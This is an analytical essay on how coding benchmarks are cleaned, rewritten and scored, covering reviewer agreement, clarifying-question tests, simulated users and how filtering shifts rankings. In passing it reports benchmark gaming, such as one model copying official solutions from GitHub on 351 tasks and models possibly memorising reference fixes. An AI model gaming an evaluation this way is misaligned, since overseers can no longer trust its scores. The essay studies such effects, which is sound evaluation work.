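The person in charge should first label a pilot set of 50 to 100 requests carefully with one or two colleagues. Their disagreements will show which instructions are unclear while they are still easy to change. In a pilot for WebDevJudge, two experts chose the better of two web pages and agreed only 65% of the time. With a written checklist for each request, agreement on 50 pairs rose to 92%. The experts were comparing pages rather than judging requests, and much of their early disagreement was about whether to call a tie, but better instructions should help just as much when reviewers decide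 what counts as "too vague".

The agreed pilot labels can then be used to test new reviewers. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks for such a test, and every developer had to pass it before joining the project. The test should include messy requests that are sound, as well as tidy ones with a hidden fault. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting whatever looks messy.

Once the real labelling begins, the person in charge should measure agreement early and repeat the measurement later, because reviewers' standards drift. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If nearly all requests are fine, two reviewers who approve everything without reading it will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, for two reviewers, corrects for this:

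κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more reviewers.

In OpenAI's data, any two reviewers gave the same verdict on a request's clarity about 77% of the time, but kappa was only somewhere between 0.10 and 0.41, depending on how many of the 589 disputed requests had one flag and how many had two. For the tests, raw agreement was lower, at 72%, but kappa was between 0.36 and 0.43. A low kappa suggests that the instructions need work, but a high one doesn't prove that the labels are right, because reviewers can all miss the same faults.

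Every removal needs a reason code, and reviewers should be able to give more than one. A short note with each code makes it possible to check the decision later.

| Code | What to note | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The readings the reviewer considered | "Infinite block map" |
| Missing material | The missing item, and whether logs show an upload | Photo wall without photos |
| Out of scope | The language or device it needs | ESP32-S3 demo |
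| Unfair grader | The test or checklist entry at fault | django-15869 |
| Duplicate | The request it repeats | A second, identical request for Tetris |
| Unsafe or private | The kind of content | A password in the text |

Fakorede and colleagues come close to this, reporting 84 removals for unclear requests and 99 for inadequate tests, with 55 tasks in both groups. That accounts for 128 of their 134 removals, and they give no reason for the other six. More than half of the tasks with unclear requests also had inadequate tests, and vice versa.

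Finally, someone who took no part in the labelling should re-read a random sample of the rejected requests, mixed with some accepted ones so that they can't tell which is which. A sample of 100 rejected requests is enough to reveal a serious problem. It would easily show the difference in the example with independent mistakes, where about 8% of the tasks removed by a majority vote are sound, compared with 39% of those removed on a single objection.

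Re-reading excluded requests can also recover reasons for exclusion that nobody recorded. If Liu and colleagues still have the 3,428 requests they left out of WebCoderBench, one person could label a random 200 of them by reason for exclusion in a few days. That sample would be enough to estimate the share excluded for each reason to within about 7 percentage points.

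## Choosing between removal, rewriting and a separate test

When reviewers find a real request that is unclear or incomplete, the benchmark builder can remove it, rewrite it, or move it to a separate test of how models handle such requests. Each option supports a different claim about models. This choice doesn't apply to out-of-scope requests, because clearer wording wouldn't help a web benchmark grade a program for a circuit board.

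### Removal and the way people write requests

When unclear tasks are removed, nobody has to guess what a user meant, and every remaining request is in the user's own words. Removal also takes little work. A high score on the remaining tasks supports a claim such as "this model does well on requests that reviewers found clear".

Removing unclear or incomplete tasks skews the sample towards people who write clearly and in detail, while most people who ask an AI model for code write very little. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions. Kim and colleagues used only the first request in each session and dropped any text that an AI agent or another tool had written in the user's place.

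| Contents of the request | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing beyond the problem itself | 88% | 7% |
| Desired behaviour (bug reports) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault (bug reports) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

A filter that kept only bug reports stating the desired behaviour would remove about 95% of real ones. The developers who wrote those reports could correct the agent in their next message, but a benchmark that gives the model a single message doesn't allow that.

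Many of these short requests are good enough to use. Kim and colleagues wrote shorter, more casual versions of 381 benchmark tasks, matching the mix of information in the real requests, and kept the original tests. All seven models solved fewer tasks with the shorter versions. Their scores fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, about a seventh of the original scores. The original descriptions of these tasks were unusually complete, so the drop might be smaller for other tasks. The ranking changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, but finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus.

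The content of a request mattered much more than its tone. Rewriting the full text in a casual style had no significant effect on any of the four models tested. Deleting the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered the success rate by 8 points, while deleting the reproduction steps and software versions did not consistently lower it. Reviewers should therefore check whether a developer could tell what the correct behaviour is, but they can tolerate slang and missing version numbers.

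In *Saving SWE-Bench* (October 2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote SWE-bench tasks to read like developers' chat requests. According to Kim and colleagues, those rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, so it is hard to tell whether missing information or different wording caused any change in scores.

Requests can also be much less complete than those in *RealSWE*. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 remove one to three kinds of information from issues in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The removed information could include the error itself, which was most strongly associated with success, although the estimates for the different kinds of information overlapped. Kim and colleagues always kept the description of the problem, which probably explains part of the difference. A report is usually worth keeping if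 it only lacks the desired behaviour, but may not be if it lacks a description of what went wrong.

### Rewriting from the request or from the answer

Rewriting keeps the subject matter that removal would lose. If people who want online shops tend to write vague requests, a benchmark that removes vague requests will have few shops in it, and one that rewrites them will have the right number. A score on the rewritten tasks can show that a model is able to build the kinds of software people ask for when given a detailed specification, but not how well it would have served the people who wrote the vague requests.

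In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite underspecified requests for web pages. They collected 123 requests from two other benchmarks, real users of a site called BigCode Arena, and showcase pages made with an AI web-building tool. Many everyday requests were so open that different models produced very different pages, and an automated grader couldn't tell whether an unexpected page was a clever interpretation of the request or a misunderstanding. Lei and colleagues therefore prompted the language model to act as a product manager and expand each underspecified request into a design document covering the page's content, how it responds to the user, and how it looks.

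People rewrote the tasks for SWE-bench Pro, working from the finished fix and its tests. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, an interface (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). One task began as only a one-line note from a developer, "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten problem statement explains that the app accepts versions 2.1 and 3.0 of vCard, a file format for contact details, but rejects 4.0, and gives steps to reproduce the fault. It adds that names, phone numbers and other standard fields must import as they did before, and that the app should ignore any field it doesn't recognise.

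The requirements add whatever the hidden tests check. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements give its exact wording. This would have fixed the Django task whose test required a warning that the task didn't state. The interface lists the names and locations of any new or changed functions that the tests call.

Models solve far more tasks with these additions. In runs with a cost limit of $2 per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with all three parts and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains many failures, especially where the model chose a different function name, but they don't report how many of the failed solutions were valid, and some models may have built the wrong thing. A person had also already rewritten the problem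 statement, so models would presumably have done even worse with the original one-line notes.

Kim and colleagues found a much smaller drop, which is consistent with this because they merged the requirements into the text of SWE-bench Pro tasks before shortening it, and still gave the models the interface.

A detailed rewrite can remove work that the model would otherwise have to do. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the requirements name the file and the exact list in which the developer must register a new data source. A developer would normally have to find that place by reading the code. This comes close to prescribing an implementation, although Deng and colleagues write that their requirements don't. They acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model carries out a change described in detail, not how well it resolves ambiguity. Even after the rewriting,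 auditors found flaws in the published set.

### One vague request rewritten in both ways

WebCoderBench's examples of vague requests include a wish for a tool to improve efficiency at work. The rewrites below are invented, but they follow the two methods.

| | Written by a "product manager" | Written from a finished solution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The request alone | A focus timer that a developer built, with its tests |
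| What to build | A to-do list with columns for today, this week and later | A timer for 25-minute work sessions |
| Behaviour | Users add tasks, drag them between columns and tick them off | At zero, the page displays "Take a break" |
| Further detail | White cards and blue buttons | The start button has the identifier "start-timer" |

Both versions are easy to grade, but they describe entirely different programs, and the user may have wanted neither. For example, someone who spends half the day renaming files would have been happiest with a tool that does that.

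Working from a finished solution makes sense for an open-source project because the maintainers accepted a particular fix. A chat request usually has no accepted answer, so a timer built by a developer is as much a guess at what the user wanted as a to-do list designed by a language model.

The user's later messages are a better source of missing details than the benchmark builder's guesses. WebCoderBench's experts merged later requests for extra functions into the opening one. If the user's second message had mentioned renaming files, it would have shown what the user wanted. Without such a message, a builder can still invent the missing details, but should label the task as partly invented and not count it as evidence of what users want.

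When a language model rewrites a task, it also does some of the planning that a benchmark might want to test. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) used tasks from three benchmarks of games, small apps and websites. Code scores rose when a requirements document was added between the original request and the coding, even without new information from the user. They rose further when the document included the user's answers to questions. Part of the benefit of a design document therefore comes from having a plan at all, and a benchmark that gives every model the same plan can't show which models plan well.

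Builders who rewrite a request should keep the original beside it. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 306 exercises in cleaning and combining tables of data. A typical ambiguity is which record to keep when the same person has registered twice. GPT-5.1-Codex, the best model, got 54.9% of the tasks right with the ambiguities left in and 85.3% with them removed. Reporting only the second figure would overstate how well the model performs in ordinary use.

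### Tests that let the model ask

A separate test keeps the request vague and grades how the model responds. Of the three treatments, this is the closest to ordinary chatbot use. It can also make a hidden requirement fair. If a user wants names sorted by surname and doesn't say so, a model that can't ask has to guess. If it can ask and doesn't, the wrong order can fairly count against it, at least in part. Scores from such a test support claims about whether a model recognizes that it needs more information and uses the answer well.

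The answer key is difficult to write because nobody knows what the person who wanted an efficiency tool would have replied to a question. The four benchmarks below avoid this problem by starting with a complete request, removing details, and keeping those details as the user's answers. Their vague requests are therefore imitations, even when they are based on real ones.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students delete one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. At each turn, the model must either ask one question or write the program. A simulated user supplies a deleted detail if the model asks for it.

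Fang and colleagues give more credit for good questions that come early. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if the model's question number *i* asks for a missing detail it hasn't already asked about, and 0 otherwise. The model's total is

Σ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1),

so a good question is worth 1 if it comes first and about 0.63 if it comes second. The final score is this total divided by the highest total possible with that number of questions.

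DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average score, 0.30, but even that overstates how well it asked for missing details. A model that needs three details but asks for only one before coding scores a perfect 1, because no model could earn more with a single question. Fang and colleagues use a second measure to penalise stopping too soon. When two details were missing, no model asked for both in more than 8% of tasks.

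Five of the six models asked fewer questions than the tasks required. The average task lacked 1.65 details, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per task, and 0.24 with extra reasoning switched on. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked 2.22 per task, but many of its questions missed the details that mattered. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the tasks when it could ask questions and 52.5% when it had the full requirements from the start.

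The results from *ClarEval* look far better. It tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous versions of 750 problems, using a simulated user whose replies follow fixed rules. GPT5-Coder's first reply covered 86.7% of the key questions. Over a whole conversation, it recovered 95.1% of the missing technical details, each after an average of 1.49 turns, compared with 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different models, but their set-ups probably explain much of the gap. ClarEval's graders look for questions in the model's reply, and one reply can contain several. In ClarifyCodeBench, the model can ask only one question at a time and can start coding instead of asking. Models may be quite good at thinking of questions once a conversation requires them, but poor at recognizing when a request needs any.

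### Vague requests for websites

*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same decision on web pages. It rewrote each of 101 detailed website requests in the style of four kinds of user: one who gives almost no detail, one who buries the request in chatter, one who describes it in metaphors and feelings, and one who makes contradictory demands. In each of the 404 resulting tasks, the model can ask the user a question, write code, inspect the page in a browser or submit the result. The completion score is the weighted share of the original requirements that the finished site meets. Here are the results for five of the nine models.

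| Model | Times it asked, per task | Tasks with unrequested elements | Completion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.01 | 62.4% | 38.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.07 | 64.1% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 31.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.01 | 27.7% | 25.7% |

Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest completion score of all nine models and asked roughly one question per hundred tasks. It scored 53.7% with the rambling user but 26.5% with the user who gave almost no detail, where questions would have helped most. The stronger models tended to write a lot of code and add things nobody had mentioned instead of asking questions.

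Wang, Hu and colleagues call these additions hallucinations, which seems harsh because anyone who builds a site from a one-line request has to add something, and a sensible default may please the user. The table also doesn't support the idea that asking more questions is enough. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most questions but still had one of the lower completion scores, perhaps partly because it submitted only 56% of its sites before the limits on turns and errors ended the session.

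Many users find out what they want by looking at a first attempt. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes this process in its test. The tested model receives a vague request, such as one for a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts, and builds a first version. An automated agent tries the site in a browser and checks it against a hidden specification, which for a shop includes refusing orders for out-of-stock items. A language model playing the user then describes what went wrong, and the tested model gets two more rounds to fix it.

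GPT-5.4 did best across the 50 projects, passing every test on 52% of them after three rounds. Its weighted pass rate on individual tests rose from 56.6% in the first round to 90.1% in the third. Kimi-K2.6's rose from 44.3% to 86.6%, so stopping after one round would have badly underrated it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested six models with the full specification and a single round. With the vague request, the models scored 9 to 18 points lower in the first round, but by the third all six had passed their full-specification scores. Some of that gain comes from ordinary debugging, which the single-round test did not allow. Allowing three rounds with the full specification too would have shown how much the vague request lowered scores.

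The models tested on these four benchmarks are older than the GPT-6 series, and newer models may ask clarifying questions more often. Benchmark builders should measure this again before assuming that models ask too few.

### How simulated users distort the results

The simulated user in ClarifyCodeBench works from a list of missing details. If a model asks about anything else, the simulated user replies that the point is not ambiguous. This answer is false when the model has asked about a real gap that the annotators overlooked, and the model may reasonably stop asking questions as a result.

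Simulated users can also know too much. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, GPT-5 played the user with access to the complete issue, and a question counted as answerable if the issue contained the answer. A real user may have closed the window with the error message, or may know things that the issue leaves out. The study still gives a good reason to report the number of questions as well as the success rate. Questions from a small model trained to ask useful, answerable ones led to the same success rate as GPT-5's, 36.8%, with 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1.

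A model could try to get round such a test by asking the user to list everything they want. Wang, Hu and colleagues prevent this by having the simulated user reveal only the details the model explicitly asks for. But this rule also penalises an approach that might work well with real users, many of whom would happily answer such a question at length.

Giving one model several jobs is risky. In Asuka-Bench, GPT-5.4 judged the websites, wrote the user's feedback and competed as a builder. There is no clear sign that it favoured itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both used the same agent software, and human experts agreed with 93% of a sample of the verdicts. But the experts did not check the feedback, and a model may follow feedback more easily if it would have written the same thing.

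The best way to check a simulated user is to have people play the user on a small sample of tasks. If the models rank in a different order with human users, the benchmark builder should fix the simulated user before publishing a ranking.

### Choosing by the question

The builder should choose the treatment according to the question the benchmark has to answer.

| Question | Treatment for defective requests |
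|---|---|
| Which model programs best from clear instructions? | Remove them |
| Which model can build the range of software people want? | Rewrite them, and keep the originals |
| Which model copes best with people who explain themselves badly? | Put them in a separate test |

Removal, rewriting and a separate test are only for requests that the benchmark's own grader can't score fairly. Before rewriting a request, the builder needs evidence of what the user wanted, such as a later message or an accepted fix. Without that evidence, it is more honest to remove the request and count it as removed.

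A benchmark can use more than one treatment as long as it reports the scores separately. If a model scores 85% on rewritten requests and 55% on the original versions, the 70% average doesn't describe its performance on either version.

Since Liu and colleagues wanted WebCoderBench to reflect what people type into a chat box, the requests they rejected as ambiguous would be worth testing separately. A benchmark builder could do this without a simulated user, by giving each model fifty of the rejected requests and having people judge the first reply. For "infinite block map", a good reply might be a question about whether the user wants a game or a map editor, or a simple scrolling world of blocks with a list of the assumptions made.

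## Measuring how filtering changes scores and rankings

A model's score before filtering is a weighted average of its score on the tasks that stay and its score on the tasks that go:

overall score = (1 − *q*) × score on kept tasks + *q* × score on removed tasks,

where *q* now stands for the share of tasks removed. Anyone who knows three of these four numbers can work out the fourth. The missing one is usually the score on the removed tasks, because a builder has little reason to keep testing models on tasks that are no longer in the benchmark.

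### GPT-4o's rise from 16% to 33.2%

In 2024, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks its reviewers had examined, and GPT-4o's best score went from 16% to 33.2%. The identity then gives

0.16 = 0.317 × 0.332 + 0.683 × *R*,

where *R* is the score on the removed tasks. It comes out at about 8%, so the removed tasks were not all impossible. If they had been, GPT-4o would have needed about 50% on the remaining tasks to reach 16% overall.

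The 8% also gives a rough estimate of how many sound tasks the filter removed. If GPT-4o failed every flawed task and solved the sound ones at the same rate as the tasks that stayed, then about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. This fits OpenAI's remark that the filter was probably too strict. But a pass doesn't prove that a task is sound. GPT-4o may have memorised the official fix, including wording that nobody could guess from the request, or the tests may have been too weak to catch wrong code.

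The calculation is approximate. The two scores come from different runs, and OpenAI ran each agent only once. To choose the 500 published tasks from the roughly 540 that survived filtering, OpenAI also kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random, which left out about 39 shorter tasks. Assuming GPT-4o would solve all 39 lowers its score on the removed tasks to about 6%, while assuming it would solve none raises the score to about 9%. Chance could move the figure by up to another 3 points in either direction.

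### Scores at each level of difficulty

The filter may have raised GPT-4o's score partly by leaving easier tasks, but the smaller share of long tasks doesn't fully explain the rise. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take a developer an hour or more to fix, compared with 9% of the published set. Even if GPT-4o had failed every long task, its overall score of 16% would mean it solved about 21% of the shorter ones, and the new mix would have raised its overall score only to about 19%. A shift from medium tasks to very short ones could have raised it further.

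OpenAI checked this more directly by comparing scores within each difficulty band. If a filter changes only the mix of easy and hard tasks, the score within each band should stay the same. This seems to have happened with SWE-bench Lite, whose builders deliberately made it easier than the full benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks.

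This is good evidence that the filter did more than change the share of tasks in each band, but it can't rule out that the filter removed the harder tasks within each band. The reviewers estimated times assuming that the task had no problems and that the developer could figure out the solution, so their estimates leave out much of the work of understanding an unclear request. Two bugs might each take 30 minutes to fix, even though one report is clear and the other is hard to interpret. Removing valid but hard-to-understand requests would raise the score in every band, just as removing impossible tasks would.

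To tell whether a score rose because the filter removed flawed tasks or because it removed difficult but fair ones, a benchmark builder needs to have a second reviewer identify the sound tasks among those removed, then score the model on them. If the model does about as well on these as on the kept tasks, removing them didn't inflate its score. If it does much worse, removing them caused part of the rise.

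### When cleaning a benchmark lowers scores

The identity can also be written as

score on kept tasks − overall score = *q* × (score on kept tasks − score on removed tasks).

Filtering raises a model's score only if the model did worse on the removed tasks than on the rest. Models usually do worse on tasks whose tests reject correct code, so removing those tasks usually raises scores. They probably do better on tasks with weak tests or requests that give away the answer, so removing those probably lowers scores. Removing WebCoderBench's 78 vague requests would lower the average score by about 0.3 points, because models scored higher on them than on the other requests.

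*UTBoost* (2025) shows how weak tests affected scores on SWE-bench Verified. It added tests, corrected the program that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong solutions that had originally passed. Amazon's coding agent had led the ranking with 55%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After these changes, both dropped to 53.6% and tied for first place.

A revision that corrects a benchmark can also make it harder. When Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) revised HumanEval in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, the scores of ten models fell by an average of 31%. The revision corrected errors but also added tests and made the problems more difficult, so the drop can't show how much the errors had inflated the old scores.

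The 2026 revision of SWE-bench Pro raised some scores and lowered others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairing 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarding 89. Some repairs changed the grade that an identical answer received. For example, the old grader could not apply its tests if the model had edited a certain supporting file, and two models lost 44 runs between them as a result. Other repairs changed what models built. One hidden test required the name "Sample" for a program stored as "Sample.app", but the request left out the rule to drop the ending. No model had solved the task before the rule was added to the request, and all five systems tested solved it afterward.

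Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access, which lowered scores. One leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked.

When a builder makes several changes like these at once, it is hard to tell from the total change in score how much each one contributed. It is better to regrade the old answers with the corrected tests first, which isolates the effect of the grader, and then rerun the models on the corrected requests. The identity doesn't apply to repairs, because a repaired task is a different task.

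### How flawed tasks hide differences between models

Flawed tasks also make models look more alike. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and one model passes 60% of the sound tasks while another passes 40%. Their published scores will be 42% and 28%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

Removing the impossible tasks restores the gap but adds no evidence about which model is better. Both models failed those tasks, so the same tasks separate them before and after. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by rescoring the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 tasks that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. The spread between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but a statistical test still could not tell any neighbouring systems apart.

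Votes are different, because a person who votes on a hopeless request may choose at random. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 70% of the time when the request makes sense, but 15% of all votes are coin flips. Model A's win rate is then

0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67%.

On the Elo scale, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points. The coin-flip votes reduce model A's lead from 147 points to about 123. Removing them improves the evidence a little, because they add noise as well as narrowing the gap between the models.

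In 2026, Arena applied a similar filter to its ranking of image generators. It used a language model to find prompts that didn't properly ask for an image, and removed about 15% of the prompts. Some users had asked for an edit without uploading a picture, others wanted a video or the text of a résumé, and one prompt just said "Random sfw". These problems resemble the missing material, out-of-scope targets and unclear requests in code benchmarks. When Arena recalculated the ranking, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them.

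Removing random votes should produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if the filter had removed sound prompts on which weak models happened to do well. Arena favors the first explanation and describes the new ranking as more stable and reliable. It showed the gains and losses in a chart but didn't publish the filter's instructions, the filter's error rate, the number of prompts removed for each reason, or any measure of stability. It also didn't report any effect of the filter on scores for the 250,000 "filtered" prompts behind its web development categories.

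A direct test would be to calculate a ranking from the removed votes alone. If people voted at random, every model should win about half of its contests. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found a suitable set of votes in Arena's text chat data, from more than 1,000 prompts containing only a greeting such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these contests, compared with 72.5% in the full dataset, although the replies often hardly differed. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. That is plausible, but some people may prefer a warmer greeting, in which case the same models would keep winning.

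### Fewer tasks and less certain rankings

Removing tasks makes the score less precise. If a model passes half of *n* independent tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.25 / *n*). The table applies this formula to WebCoderBench's original sample, its final set, and a set the size of SWE-bench Verified, treating every task as pass-or-fail.

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
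| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 1,572 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |

This loss of precision is often worth accepting. A common measure of total error adds the square of the bias to the square of the standard error. By that measure, cutting 5,000 tasks to 1,572 reduces the error if it removes a bias of more than about 1 point, and cutting them to 500 does so if it removes more than about 2 points. SWE-bench's flawed tasks distorted GPT-4o's score by far more than that. But if only 1% of tasks are flawed, a filter that discards two thirds of all tasks will probably add more error than it removes. Removing duplicates reduces precision less than the table suggests, because a second copy of a request adds little information.

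Differences between models are easier to measure than the scores themselves, because all the models attempt the same tasks. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If model A alone passes *b* tasks and model B alone passes *c*, the difference is significant at the 5% level when |*b* − *c*| is larger than about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*). *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that systems ranked next to each other in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified typically disagreed on 61 tasks. A lead would therefore need to be about 15 tasks to be significant, but the typical lead was one task. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, the difference was significant for 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The larger number of tasks explains only part of this, since the systems on the full benchmark also varied much more in ability.

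### Changes of rank after filtering

Results like these make it hard to interpret a change of rank after filtering. *UTBoost* reports changes in 11 of 45 positions on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite. But before those changes, Amazon's agent led devlo by only four tasks out of 500, so this was never good evidence that it was better.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, found larger changes. They had an AI agent use records of earlier attempts to look for problems in each task, then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified ranking without the flagged tasks. The top 15 systems' scores rose by roughly 11 to 13 points. The top three kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. The table converts the paper's percentages into task counts, which may be off by one.

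| Tasks solved | Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 374 (15th place) | 384 (5th place) |
| The 392 kept tasks | 345 (7th place) | 343 (13th place) |
| The 108 removed tasks | 29 | 41 |

The two systems did almost equally well on the kept tasks, so EPAM's original lead came from the removed ones, at least some of which must have been solvable. EPAM's agent may have been better at working out what these tasks required, which would be a good reason to rank it higher. It may instead have been lucky or remembered more of the official fixes.

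Chance alone probably doesn't explain the swing. EPAM's agent went from 10 tasks ahead to 2 behind, a change of 12. If the two systems disagreed on 61 tasks, as neighbours on this leaderboard typically do, removing 108 tasks at random would seldom change the gap by more than eight or nine. But these two systems moved the most among the 15, and extreme results are usually due partly to luck. Neither the old lead nor the new one is large enough to show which system is better.

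The effect of filtering also depends on how serious the issues are. Wang and colleagues define a minor issue as one that sufficient expertise can resolve, so removing tasks with minor issues takes out some that are awkward but solvable. When they removed only the tasks with major issues, about 36 of the 500, scores rose by around 5 points and most systems moved two places or fewer in the rankings. The major flags were also more accurate. Human reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 sampled major flags on SWE-bench Verified, but only 63% of minor flags in a separate sample from 12 benchmarks.

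A builder can work out in advance how easily the removed tasks could reverse a ranking. The identity also holds for the gap between two models' scores, so the model that leads on the kept tasks falls behind overall if the other model's lead on the removed tasks is more than (1 − *q*) / *q* times as large. Suppose model A leads by 4 points on the kept tasks. If the filter removed 10% of the tasks, model B would need to lead by more than 36 points on those to come out ahead overall. If the filter removed 69%, as WebCoderBench's did, a lead of about 2 points would be enough.

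*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives an equivalent threshold and tests how often such reversals happen in WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict links between word meanings. WN18RR leaves out most of the word meanings in its source dictionary. When Li added them back as possible answers, they made up 63% of the choices in an average question, but only one of 15 pairs of models clearly changed order, and that pair kept its order on a second measure of accuracy. Reversals are therefore possible, but excluding a large share of the items doesn't make them likely.

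The threshold matters only for removed tasks that are sound. A higher score on flawed tasks, such as requests to copy a missing screenshot, is no reason to prefer a model.

### Filtering by what current models can solve

Filters that depend on the models' own results cause an extra problem, because the models help to choose the test that will rank them.

Some builders make a benchmark harder by removing tasks that most models on a panel solve. This puts every model on the panel at a disadvantage compared with models outside it. For example, if the other panel members are evenly split on each of 100 tasks, model A's result decides whether each task stays. If model A passes 50 of them, the filter removes those 50, and model A scores zero on the 50 that remain. An equally good model from outside the panel would pass about 25 of the remaining tasks on average.

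Li proved that a panel model can't gain from its own vote in this way, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the disadvantage persisted when the models received the tasks in a different prompt format, so rerunning the models may not fully remove it. When models from one family made up half the panel, other members of that family also did slightly worse. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a much larger effect when a single model did the filtering. Models built on the same base model as the filter dropped several places, except for the weakest, which could not fall further.

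The same concern applies to the Hard split of SWE-bench Pro V2, which consists of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. If those tasks were chosen partly because Gemini failed them, its low score partly reflects the selection. The fairest way to build such a set is to use one group of models to choose the tasks and then rank a different group on them.

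Other builders do the reverse and remove tasks that no model can solve, assuming they are broken. Some are broken. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose requests they had repaired, and before the repair every model configuration they tried had failed the same 18. But *Coding Agents Have Converged* suggests that many unsolved tasks are just hard. The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified all failed the same 51 tasks, and OpenAI's reviewers had estimated that a third of those would take more than an hour. The reviewers had rated about seven of the 51 as taking under 15 minutes, which are the ones a builder should inspect first.

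Removing every unsolved task also hides future progress. If the builder deletes 50 sound tasks that no current model can solve, the first model that can solve them will get no credit for it.

A milder version of this bias arises when builders look for flaws only where models fail. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this approach to clean samples from 15 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, logic and reading. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, then removed bad questions and corrected wrong reference answers. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions, and the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. In a set of high school mathematics questions, only about 5% of the models' errors came from flawed questions.

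The method is efficient, but as Vendrow and colleagues point out, it misses any flawed question for which every model's answer matches the answer key. In a code benchmark, it would miss a task whose tests are so weak that every solution passes. The corrected scores are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Dan and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model compare the request with the tests for every task, whether or not models had passed it.

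### Finding flawed tasks from the pattern of results

Model results can also help find flaws without deciding what to remove. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average contains all the information in the results about a model's ability, its chance of passing a task must follow the Rasch model. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for votes, with the model's ability and the task's difficulty in place of the two models' strengths.

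Under this formula, a better model is more likely to pass every task, so models that pass one task should be more likely to pass any other. If weak models pass a task more often than strong ones, its results will tend to correlate negatively with those of other tasks, and someone should review the task.

Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks, none of them for code, and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asked for a price in dollars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the form used in the question. A hidden test that accepts only one exact message has much the same fault.

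Correcting such faults can greatly change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after revision. Such a large jump is possible because most leading models score close to 100% on GSM8K, so only a few points separate the top from the bottom.

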